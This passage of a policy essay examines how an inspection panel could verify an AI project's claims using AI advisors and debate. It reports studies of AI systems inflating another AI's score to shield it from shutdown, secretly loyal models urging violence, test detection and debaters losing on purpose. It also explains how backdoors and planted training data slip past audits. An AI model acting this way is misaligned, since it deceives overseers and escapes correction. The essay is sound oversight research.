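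Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, and it decides what information qualifies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much this power can matter. METR had unusually deep access to the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

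A parliamentary committee that relied on such a report would have to trust the evaluator, much as it would have to trust an AI advisor. An inspection agreement could avoid this by letting the inspectors see the unredacted version. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, but the recipient is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

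The restriction on internal models would be especially awkward for the panel. It has to judge a model that the project has just finished and may never release, which is the kind of model that Transluce cannot write about.

Critics say that OpenAI has given evaluators less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in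 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly how it worked, and under what limits, as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will likewise publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. An inspectorate could easily adopt the same rule. A list of the records that a project refused to show its inspectors would help a parliament decide how far to trust their verdict.

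All of these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked its evaluators could decline to renew their access. Inspectors under an international agreement would need a right of entry that the project could not cancel.

### Whose AI do the evaluators use?

These evaluators examine the developers' models, but it is less clear how much they also use those models as assistants. METR's team at Anthropic has company equipment and can use internal tools, so it may well be able to use Anthropic's AI to search the company's records. OpenAI provides Transluce's computing power and on-site devices, while Transluce can bring some of its own tools and tests. Goodfire will use its own software to study what happens inside OpenAI's models.

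Inspectors will be strongly tempted to use the host's AI because it is probably the best one available and is already cleared to read the files. An inspector who has two days and refuses to use it could leave most of the records unread. Inspectors could reasonably let the host's AI find and sort records, but never accept its claim that a record does not exist. They could hide a few test records among the files before the search and see whether the AI finds them, but an AI that recognized the test could pass it and still leave out an important file.

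## How can overseers tell whether their AI is reliable and loyal to them?

Suppose the panel's advisor searches the project's files and leaves out a log that shows extra training. The advisor might be secretly loyal to the project, it might have misread the log in the same way as the project's AI, or the two systems might be cooperating when they should oppose each other. The inspectors would see the same omission in each case, but they would need different checks to find the cause.

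| Fault | Where it comes from | Most useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | Someone trained the advisor to favor them | Tests that change only the organization's name; training records; a model from another developer |
| Shared errors | Both systems learned from similar data in similar ways | Evidence that does not come from an AI, such as a meter reading |
| Cooperation | One system recognizes or favors the other | Different developers; errors that the panel plants to see whether the challenger objects |

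A model from another developer is good protection against a secret loyalty, because few people could tamper with both models. It protects much less against errors that both models make.

### What a compromised supplier can do

For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to the governments of more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened its machines so that they could read customers' messages.

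The machines passed the test that any customer could run, which was to scramble a message and unscramble it again. The weakness was in the scrambling method, where only a skilled codebreaker would have found it. Most of the company's staff didn't know about the weakness, so their sincerity wasn't evidence that the machines were secure either.

After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina began to suspect that its cipher machines were compromised. The company that sold them sent an expert, who blamed an older device and said that the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. An inspectorate that suspects its AI advisor should therefore not rely on the supplier to investigate.

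Crypto AG also sold secure machines to some friendly governments and weak ones to others, so one customer's satisfaction did not prove that another's machines were safe. An AI developer could do the same by serving the panel a different version of its model. It could also do more harm than Crypto AG, because an AI model can influence what its users believe as well as expose what they write.

### What audits found in models with a secret loyalty

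*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested whether auditors could find a secret loyalty in models that had one. In a black-box audit, the auditor can question a model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. The models were versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Each model was loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

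The researchers compared five levels of auditor knowledge:

1. The auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows what situation sets off the loyalty, but not whom it serves.
4. The auditor knows whom it serves, but not what sets it off.
5. The auditor knows both.

The table shows how often five simple methods exposed the loyalty, with 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level.

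| Method | Levels 1–3, all sizes | Level 4, 1.5 billion | Level 4, 7 billion | Level 4, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 0% | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Writing the start of its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Having it continue a plain text | 0% | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Having it write the user's messages too | 0% | 10% | 0% | 7% |

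Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations. At levels 1 to 3, it could not distinguish the disloyal models from clean ones. At level 5, people who read its conversations saw the loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of them. But the clean version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so such answers are weak evidence without a clean model for comparison.

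These are small samples. If a loyalty shows itself in a share *q* of test conversations, an audit of *n* conversations misses it with probability

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a test method exposes an AI's hidden loyalty in 10% of answers, an auditor who checks 30 answers will still find nothing about 4% of the time. If the loyalty appears in one conversation in 1,000, an audit of 300 conversations will miss it 74% of the time, and the auditor would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the tests never include the situation that triggers the loyalty, running more of them does not help.

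The models were small, and their loyalty was deliberately narrow. An advisor that slanted many ordinary judgments in the project's favor would reveal its loyalty more often. But Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could create a more reliable loyalty than the one they made.

### The panel can guess whom a disloyal advisor would serve

Someone auditing a general-purpose chatbot for secret loyalties has to consider many people it might serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a May 2026 essay, counts about 25 high-priority suspects, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 if technical staff who could tamper with training are included. The panel's list is much shorter: the project, the governments behind it, the advisor's supplier and perhaps a rival. The panel can also guess when an advisor would act on a secret loyalty,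 since loyalty to the project would matter most during an inspection of the project. The panel therefore starts close to level 5.

An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to a particular politician can check by repeating the audit with other politicians' names. Lamerton and Roger did this with the middle-sized model, using four other politicians. Their simple methods drew out the loyal behavior 18% of the time for the politician the model was loyal to and 4% to 8% of the time for the others.

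An inspectorate could do the same with old inspection files that contain a known violation. It would make two versions of each file, identical except that one is about the project and the other is about an invented organization. If the advisor reported the violation in 90 of 100 files about the invented organization but only 60 of 100 about the project, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. A gap of 90 to 85 easily could, and the inspectorate would need about 700 files of each kind to reliably detect a real difference that small. An AI can read that many quickly, but the inspectorate would have to prepare them before the two-day inspection.

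The test works even if nobody planted the bias. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that in July 2025, users found Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looking up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. A copy of the project's model could favor the project for the same reason.

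### Four defenses and their limits

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three ways to turn a model against its users. A political bias is fairly easy to find in ordinary tests. A backdoor is harmful behavior that a particular phrase sets off. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty looks for chances to help its real master without needing a trigger phrase. Banerjee and Aarne thought models at the time were not yet capable of such loyalty but might be soon.

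They propose four defenses, which an inspectorate could adapt as follows.

| Defense | What it does | What an inspectorate could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Stops people from tampering with a model or its training data | Check that the model's digital fingerprint matches the approved version; let no one person replace the model | A model that was disloyal from the start keeps the same fingerprint |
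| Data auditing | Searches training data for planted examples and records where the data came from | Demand the data, or choose a model with published data | A tiny amount of planted data can be enough |
| Model auditing | Tests the model's behavior and examines its internals | Run the name-changing test; let outside experts study the weights | Tests can miss a narrow loyalty, and internals are hard to read |
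| AI control | Restricts and monitors a model that may be disloyal | Cut off its network access; require a record for each claim | It cannot make bad advice harmless |

Control is easy for a panel to adopt because it doesn't require proof that the model is loyal. But it works best when the danger is a harmful action, such as deleting a file. An advisor does harm by misleading the people who read its advice, so the panel would have to check the advice itself.

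In Lamerton and Roger's study, checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and had another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for suspicious content.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations with the highest rating | How many of those were planted |
|---|---|---|
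| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

About 12 of the 100 conversations in the first sample would have been planted, so the monitor gave the top rating to fewer than half of the planted ones, but a single top rating would still be enough to start an investigation.

The planted share could be far smaller in practice. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters. They imagine a large model trained on 100 trillion tokens (pieces of words), with a filter that removes 99.9% of planted text. An attacker could get 250 documents past the filter by planting about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the data. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of the smallest share that Lamerton and Roger tested, and a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain none of it. Some planted text also looks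 harmless. Text planted using a method called Phantom Transfer got past defenders who knew exactly what the attack was trying to achieve.

The panel would also need the data in the first place, and many developers of open-weight models keep it secret.

### Is the threat addressable?

A 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argues that defenders have an advantage against secret loyalties that they lack against bad goals an AI develops by accident. A secret loyalty always serves somebody, so auditors can test for one suspected beneficiary at a time. The paper calls for technical research because laws, market pressure and public scrutiny can deal only with loyalties that people know about.

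*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives further reasons for optimism. Defenders could plant secret loyalties in their own models and study the traces this leaves. Someone caught planting a secret loyalty once will find it hard to try again. And different companies' models are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person, so they can check each other's work.

The Crypto AG case is a reason not to rely too much on deterrence, because nobody publicly confirmed the arrangement until after the CIA had sold off the company. The argument that several companies could check each other is stronger, but according to the essay itself, one company will probably pull far ahead of the rest, leaving no equal to check it. Inspectors would face the same problem if the project had no rivals. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* likewise warns that secret loyalties could be especially hard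 to detect when an AI project is technologically far ahead of the bodies that oversee it.

So "addressable" describes what research might achieve more than what an inspectorate can do now. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists weaknesses in every current defense, including the monitors. In one experiment it cites, 32 planted examples were enough to put a backdoor into an AI filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the filter still worked well enough that testers might not have noticed.

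The summary also advises governments to get their testing tools from someone other than the developer of the model they are testing. Lamerton and Roger's audit met this standard, since they used Anthropic's tools on models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An inspectorate that tested a Claude model with Petri and had another Claude model score the results would not meet it.

### Can experts look inside the model?

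A loyalty that never appears in a model's answers might still be visible in its internal activity. Interpretability researchers, who study how that activity produces behavior, can sometimes find a hidden objective that questioning misses. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying such methods on their models.

Nobody can yet certify a model as loyal by examining its internals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely toward work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

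Any advisor on the panel that inspects the project has to think about it. An expert who found strong activity inside an advisor connected with the project's name would therefore have to decide whether it reflected loyalty or just knowledge of the subject.

Inspectors can more easily read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Lindsey worries that this written reasoning is becoming less informative because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Innocent-looking reasoning from an advisor is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than it would have been a year or two ago.

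### An advisor may recognize a test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during those tests. University researchers had helped expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. AI models can also detect when they are being tested, and a disloyal one could behave well until the test is over.

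Developers try to make their tests more realistic, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a new version of Petri with this aim. The blog also reports in January 2026 that the company's audits could catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company. Such a model is much easier to catch than an advisor that lies about only one organization.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. An inspectorate should therefore run its own checks even when a supplier reports good scores.

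An inspectorate can test its AI advisor by slipping files with known answers into the advisor's real work. It should keep these files secret, because a model could recognize a published case, and change dates and other details that would make an old file stand out.

### Why three judges can be worth fewer than two

A perfectly loyal advisor can still make the same mistakes as the project's AI. Suppose three AI judges each check the project's claims and are each wrong about 20% of them. If their errors are independent, any two of them are both wrong about 4% of the claims (0.2 × 0.2). If the judges share misconceptions, this happens more often. For two judges with the same error rate, the correlation between their errors is

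ρ = (*b* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of claims that each judge gets wrong and *b* is the share that both get wrong. If both are wrong about 10.4% of the claims, the correlation is (0.104 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured an average of 0.39 among nine AI models from seven families.

The table shows the results for the three judges, on the assumption that correlated judges give one shared answer to some claims and judge the others independently.

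| Error correlation | Majority is right | All three agree | They are wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 52.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 85.8% | 71.2% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 20.0% |

Correlated judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Three judges with a correlation of 0.4 count as about 1.7 independent judges under the formula for effective votes.

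The same calculation applies to an advisor that checks the project's AI. If each is wrong on 20% of claims and their errors are independent, the advisor will miss 20% of the project AI's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.4, it will miss 52% (10.4 / 20). So an advisor can do well on general tests and still miss about half of the project AI's mistakes.

Real panels show this pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, all nine would almost never give the same wrong answer. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

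### Do different developers' models make different mistakes?

Mixing models from different families helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to judge product descriptions for online shops. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any of its members, whereas in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* the best single model did about as well as that paper's full panel or better.

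*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026), an audit of AI judges, also tested juries. On a set of deliberately misleading examples, errors in repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so extra votes added almost nothing. For MiniMax models, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. All the judges had the same instructions, which may have caused some of their shared mistakes.

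In the audit, reversing the order of two answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges. A panel that uses AI judges could easily test their reliability by running each debate twice, swapping the order of the debaters the second time. It could then send any claim with conflicting verdicts to a person.

Using AIs with different designs may not make their errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, an AI judge that gives probabilities without explanations. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

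AI judges are also too generous to models similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges grade 39 models' answers to difficult questions. Judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, but the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

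Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. An inspectorate that chooses a stronger advisor may therefore get one that understands the project's records better but shares more of the project AI's blind spots.

An inspectorate can measure this on old cases, but simple agreement is misleading. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time would agree on whether a claim is true in 82% of cases even if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). One measure that Goel and colleagues discuss, called error consistency, corrects for this:

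*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two systems agreed on 94% of cases, *k* would be (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67. An inspectorate choosing between two equally accurate advisors should take the one with the lower *k*.

### Many reassuring reports can share one flaw

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how correlated evidence can mislead people even when no AI is trying to deceive them. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but an inspection panel faces the same difficulty when it combines several reports about one model.

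Suppose the panel has three reports that the project's model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 0.1%. But all three may assume that the model did not recognize that it was being tested. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and all three reports would be wrong if it were, the chance that all three are wrong is at least 5%. The panel should check what each report assumes before counting them as separate evidence.

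Bowkis and colleagues add that training an AI to win human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Inspectors may not find these errors even if they read the advisor's reports more carefully.

The best remedy is evidence from outside the models. An ordinary computer program can add up the log, and an inspector can read a power meter, without relying on a language model that may have misconceptions. There may be no such check for a claim about what a model can do. In that case, the panel would need specialists who work out their own answer before they see the advisor's. People can share misconceptions too, as the experiments with voting judges showed, but theirs may differ from the models'.

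### Would systems that should oppose each other cooperate?

A challenger could help the project without saying anything false, just by raising weak objections and leaving out the strong one. It would look like an honest challenger of modest ability.

Nobody seems to have caught AI debaters doing this in a real hearing, but some related findings are worrying. In 2026, a team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported that leading models, without being told to, sometimes protected another AI from shutdown, for instance by inflating its performance score. These situations were staged, and protecting another AI from shutdown differs from helping it win an argument.

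Copies of one model may be able to pass information in ways that people cannot see. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, a 2025 finding in which one model passed a trait to another through training data with no visible connection to it. This worked only when both models came from the same base model. It happened during training, not during a conversation, so it does not show that two copies could exchange secret messages in a debate. Models can also detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, as Bowkis and colleagues note, so removing names from a transcript may not stop a model from recognizing its copy.

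The usual reply is that debate rewards only the winner, so a debater that helps its opponent loses. Experiments by Kenton and colleagues support this, since their trained critic rarely agreed with solutions, even correct ones.

This reply is less convincing for an inspection, because the challenger's training is already over. A general-purpose assistant that has learned to be agreeable may not be inclined to attack another AI's statement. A challenger with a secret loyalty to the project may have learned to lose on purpose.

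The panel can plant errors to check whether the challenger is cooperating with the project's AI. It could insert a false subtotal into several statements, tell the challenger that the project's AI wrote some and an unrelated system wrote the rest, and compare how often the challenger objects to each group. It could also have another program rephrase the debaters' messages to each other, which would remove many clues about who wrote them but might also lose technical details. The simplest precaution is to use a challenger from a different developer, which also guards against secret loyalties.

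### How arms inspectors learn to trust their instruments

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem with equipment. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but a full radiation measurement could reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The two countries therefore need an instrument they both trust. Authentication gives the inspectors confidence that the instrument works properly and that nobody has tampered with it, while certification gives the host country confidence that it is safe and will not leak secrets.

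Britain and Norway began working on such an instrument together in 2007. It measures radiation behind an "information barrier" and shows only a green or red light. The barrier protects the host's secrets, but it also prevents an inspector from checking whether the light matches the measurement.

One solution is to choose at random among identical units. Suppose the host builds ten, and the inspectors pick one to use and another to take apart. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will find out. Its best strategy is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspectors use a rigged unit and take apart a clean one (5/10 × 5/9). If the inspectors take apart five units, the host's best chance falls to 10%.

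Another solution is to use parts too old to have been rigged for the task. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented a measuring device built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Its designers could hardly have planned for it to produce false results in an inspection decades later.

| Step in arms control | Does it work for an AI advisor? |
|---|---|
| Test the instrument on a known source | Partly. The panel can use files with known answers, but the advisor may recognize a test |
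| Choose at random among identical units | Yes for the computer. Copies of a model all share the same faults, so the panel would have to choose among different models |
| Take another unit apart | Yes for the computer, poorly for the model, since experts cannot yet fully read its internals |
| Seal the instrument between uses | Yes. A digital fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed the model |
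| Use parts older than the dispute | Yes, with a model frozen before the training run, though it will be less capable |
| Let the host examine the equipment | Yes. The project can inspect the panel's computer and keep its storage drives afterward |

Choosing randomly among different models would also make tampering less worthwhile. If the panel chose one of five suitable models by lot on the first morning, a project that had corrupted one of them would have a 20% chance of getting that one. The project would have to rehearse its briefing against all five.

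Crypto AG sold different versions of its products to different customers. To guard against a supplier doing the same, the panel could also download an open-weight model anonymously from a public site and compare its fingerprint with those of copies that universities and companies already use. A supplier could then deceive the panel only by deceiving everyone else who uses the file.

Model weights are in one respect easier to authenticate than a radiation detector, because two copies with the same fingerprint are identical, and checking this takes minutes and destroys nothing. However, the fingerprint has to cover the advisor's instructions and software as well as its weights, since, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, someone could leave the model untouched and hide a backdoor's trigger phrase in its instructions. The panel should also calculate the fingerprint on its own computer, because a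 compromised machine could display the expected fingerprint whatever model it was running.

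## How would an inspection use these tools, and how much would they change the verdict?

The panel has only two days, even with an advisor and a challenger it has some reason to trust. If inspectors judge about as well as the best groups in the newest laboratory study, the tools could nearly double the panel's chance of finding a single false claim among dozens. The tools would rarely be enough to prove a violation. The table shows one way to spend the two days.

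| When | What the panel does | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before arrival | Writes each question as a claim and its exact opposite | Both statements could be true, or neither |
| Day 1, first hour | Copies the records and takes their digital fingerprints | The project offers summaries, or wants to give its briefing first |
| Day 1, late morning | Has each inspector privately write down first judgments | All five give the same answer for the same reason |
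| Day 1, afternoon | Hears the briefing while an advisor reads along | The advisor objects to nearly every answer, or to none |
| Day 2, morning | Reads short debates on the claims it is least sure of | Inspectors remember who argued well but cannot name a record |
| Day 2, midday | Votes separately, before any discussion | The panel flags claims it knows to be true |
| Day 2, afternoon | Sends doubtful claims for physical or technical checks | The checks go to the easiest claims, not the most doubtful ones |

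### Who writes the question?

"Did the project comply?" contains too many separate questions for anyone to settle in two days. The panel could start with a narrower claim: "From March 1 to June 30, the listed data centers used no more than 10,000 units of computing to train this model or any earlier version of it." If the claim didn't mention earlier versions, the project could tell the truth about one run and leave out another that it had built on.

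The opposite statement has to be just as exact. Suppose the real total was 10,500 units. If the project's AI defends 9,800 and the challenger has to defend 15,000, both are wrong, and the project may win because its figure is closer. Having the challenger defend "more than 10,000" would leave no gap. Carro and colleagues wrote their 100 pairs of statements by hand, and no subject experts checked them. A panel could ask its advisor to look for a case where both statements would be true or both false.

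The project could gain even more by influencing which claims the panel debates. Suppose 20 of its 100 claims are false, and it steers the panel toward 40 true ones. A panel that is right 65% of the time will wrongly flag about 14 of them, then spend the second afternoon checking those while nobody checks the false claims. The laboratory results offer little reassurance here because, as Carro and colleagues point out, their debaters argued fixed statements. The study therefore measures how judges do on average, not how they do on claims an opponent would choose.

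The wording of a question can also decide which side has the burden of proof. "There is no evidence that the model can help build a weapon" is easy to defend if the project ran few tests. "The tests show that the model cannot help build a weapon" is much harder to defend, and it is the better claim to debate when a mistake could be disastrous.

The governments should settle the rules of debate when they sign the agreement, before anyone knows which side each rule will help. These rules include word limits, speaking order, the evidence each side may use and what happens after a tie. The panel would then write the questions, and the challenger could add a few after searching the records. The project could object to the wording but not veto it. Inspectors may also want a particular result, so the panel should publish its questions with its verdict.

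### Records first, then private judgments

The panel should copy the records before any briefing, because its questions will reveal its doubts to the project's staff, who could then alter the relevant files. Digital fingerprints of the files, taken in the first hour, would expose such changes.

After some time with the records, each inspector writes down a verdict on every claim and a confidence rating. In the Delphi method, which *BARD* (2020) describes as a way of pooling people's judgments, anonymous participants also answer alone before they see anyone else's answers. This makes the first answers more independent and reduces the pressure to conform.

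People often stay with a number once they have seen it. At a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office, which audits government spending, participants saw the median of their individual ratings before they tried to agree. They adopted that median for 31 of 35 options, according to *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020). The medians may have been sensible, but inspectors could hold just as firmly to a figure from the project's briefing.

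Private judgments cannot remove a bias that the whole panel already shares. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), a group's average bias in the first round predicted its members' later errors more strongly than each member's own first-round bias did. If all five inspectors start with the same answer for the same reason, they could ask the advisor to make the best case for the other answer before the briefing begins.

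The first judgments also help the panel choose what to debate. An inspector might need five minutes to read a short debate and record a verdict, so a four-hour morning allows at most 48 debates, and fewer if the inspectors open any files. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more accuracy from a debate than confident ones. That difference could be due to chance, but it still seems sensible to start with claims that leave the inspectors unsure or divided. Claims that a simple program can settle, such as whether the figures in the log add up, need no debate.

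### The briefing and the debates

The advisor reads the briefing as it happens and sends the inspectors private notes. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the warden also talked some people out of good decisions, so inspectors should treat a note as a reason to ask a question and never count it as a vote.

The debates take place on the second morning so that the challenger has a night to compare the briefing with the records. Both debaters write at the same time, under word limits that keep a critic from winning by volume alone. They must attach one of the copied records to every factual statement.

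Style could still sway the inspectors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. Two AI debaters who knew the whole story accused different suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated use of early information. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was accusing the right person. If only the dishonest side used such a style, the accuracy of a panel that was normally right 65% of the time would fall to about 56%.

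The researchers used only styles that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an ordinary difference in style may matter less. But an organization could select its style the same way, by testing drafts on AI judges before the inspection.

Liu and colleagues mention checklists and explicit criteria among the remedies for biased judgment. The panel could have each inspector state on a one-page form which record decided the claim, what it shows and whether the inspector has opened it. Anyone who could not answer would mark the claim as doubtful, however convincing a debater was.

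Inspectors hand in their forms before they talk, and the panel gives more weight to confident votes. Talking did not make the judges in Carro and colleagues' study more accurate, but it may help people estimate quantities. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), people estimated numbers alone and then agreed on an estimate in groups of five. Combining a few of these group estimates gave better answers than combining the individual estimates of a crowd. So the inspectors could each write down how much power they think a site used, then discuss the figures, and still vote separately on whether the project's claim is true.

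### What happens to 100 claims?

Suppose 100 claims go through such hearings over several inspections, and 20 of them are false. Assume the panel is right 65% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. This figure comes from a laboratory study in which confidence-weighted votes by groups of three were right 65.3% of the time after a debate.

If *f* is the share of claims that are false and *a* is the panel's accuracy, the probability that a flagged claim is false is

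*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)).

| Result of the hearing | False claims | True claims | Total | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel flags the claim | 13 | 28 | 41 | 32% |
| Panel passes the claim | 7 | 52 | 59 | 12% |
| Two panels flag it, independent errors | 8 | 10 | 18 | 46% |
| Two panels flag it, error correlation of 0.4 | 10 | 17 | 27 | 38% |

About two-thirds of a single panel's flags are false alarms, and a third of the false claims pass. When two panels with independent errors both flag a claim, the claim is still slightly more likely to be true than false. If one panel flags a claim and the other passes it, the probability that it is false returns to 20%, the same as before either hearing.

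Shared errors make the second panel less useful. In an extreme case from *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three AI judges was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge.

The hearing is more useful for deciding which claims to check. Suppose one of 40 debated claims is false, and the panel has time to check eight of them physically. It has a 20% chance of finding the false claim if it picks the eight at random, and about a 37% chance if it picks them from the claims it flagged. Adding a second independent panel, and starting with the claims that both panels flagged, raises the chance to about 50%.

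These results depend heavily on the 65%, which comes from only 72 groups, so the true figure could be between about 54% and 76%. Inspectors with authentic records might do better, but they might also do worse, because half of the statements in the experiment were false and a real inspector may see mostly true ones. UK AISI warns that auditors may find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they read is fine.

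A real panel may also be better at recognizing true claims than false ones, or the reverse. The judges in the study chose between two statements, so the study did not measure how readily people accept a claim from the organization they are inspecting. AI judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, such approvals made up at least 70% of the AI judges' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and procedures. A panel with the same tendency might flag 8 of the 20 false claims and only 4 of the 80 true ones. Two-thirds of its flags would be right, but it would let 12 false claims pass.

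### Which claims can a hearing settle?

Inspectors can use a hearing to settle a claim if the debate leads them to something they can then check for themselves, such as whether the model that passed the tests has the same fingerprint as the one the run produced. The panel can also safely use a vote to decide what to do next, such as which engineer to interview.

For claims about what a model cannot do, or about data centers that the project may have hidden, inspectors can use a vote only to set priorities. To check these claims, they would have to rely mostly on the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, each of which has weaknesses.

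| Doubtful claim | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The run used 9,800 units | Repeat parts of the training on trusted chips and compare the total with power readings | Unsolved technical problems; someone has to build and install the equipment |
| The chips did only the declared work | Intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Nobody deleted any logs | Interview engineers separately | Some may lie well |
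| There is no hidden data center | Ask member governments for intelligence | Other parties find it hard to verify |

Only the interviews could start on the second afternoon without much preparation. The governments would have to install any monitoring devices before the training run, so the agreement has to provide for them.

The panel must accept or reject the project's statement by the end of the second day, but neither verdict suits a claim with a 32% chance of being false. The agreement should allow a third verdict, "not established", which would give the project a deadline to supply better evidence and keep the model out of use until then. Otherwise the project could gain by making its records slow to check.

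The inspection also needs a rule for refusals. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that inspectors could presume it hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The panel would then not have to prove what was in a log the project refused to show.

### What economists expect from opposing advocates

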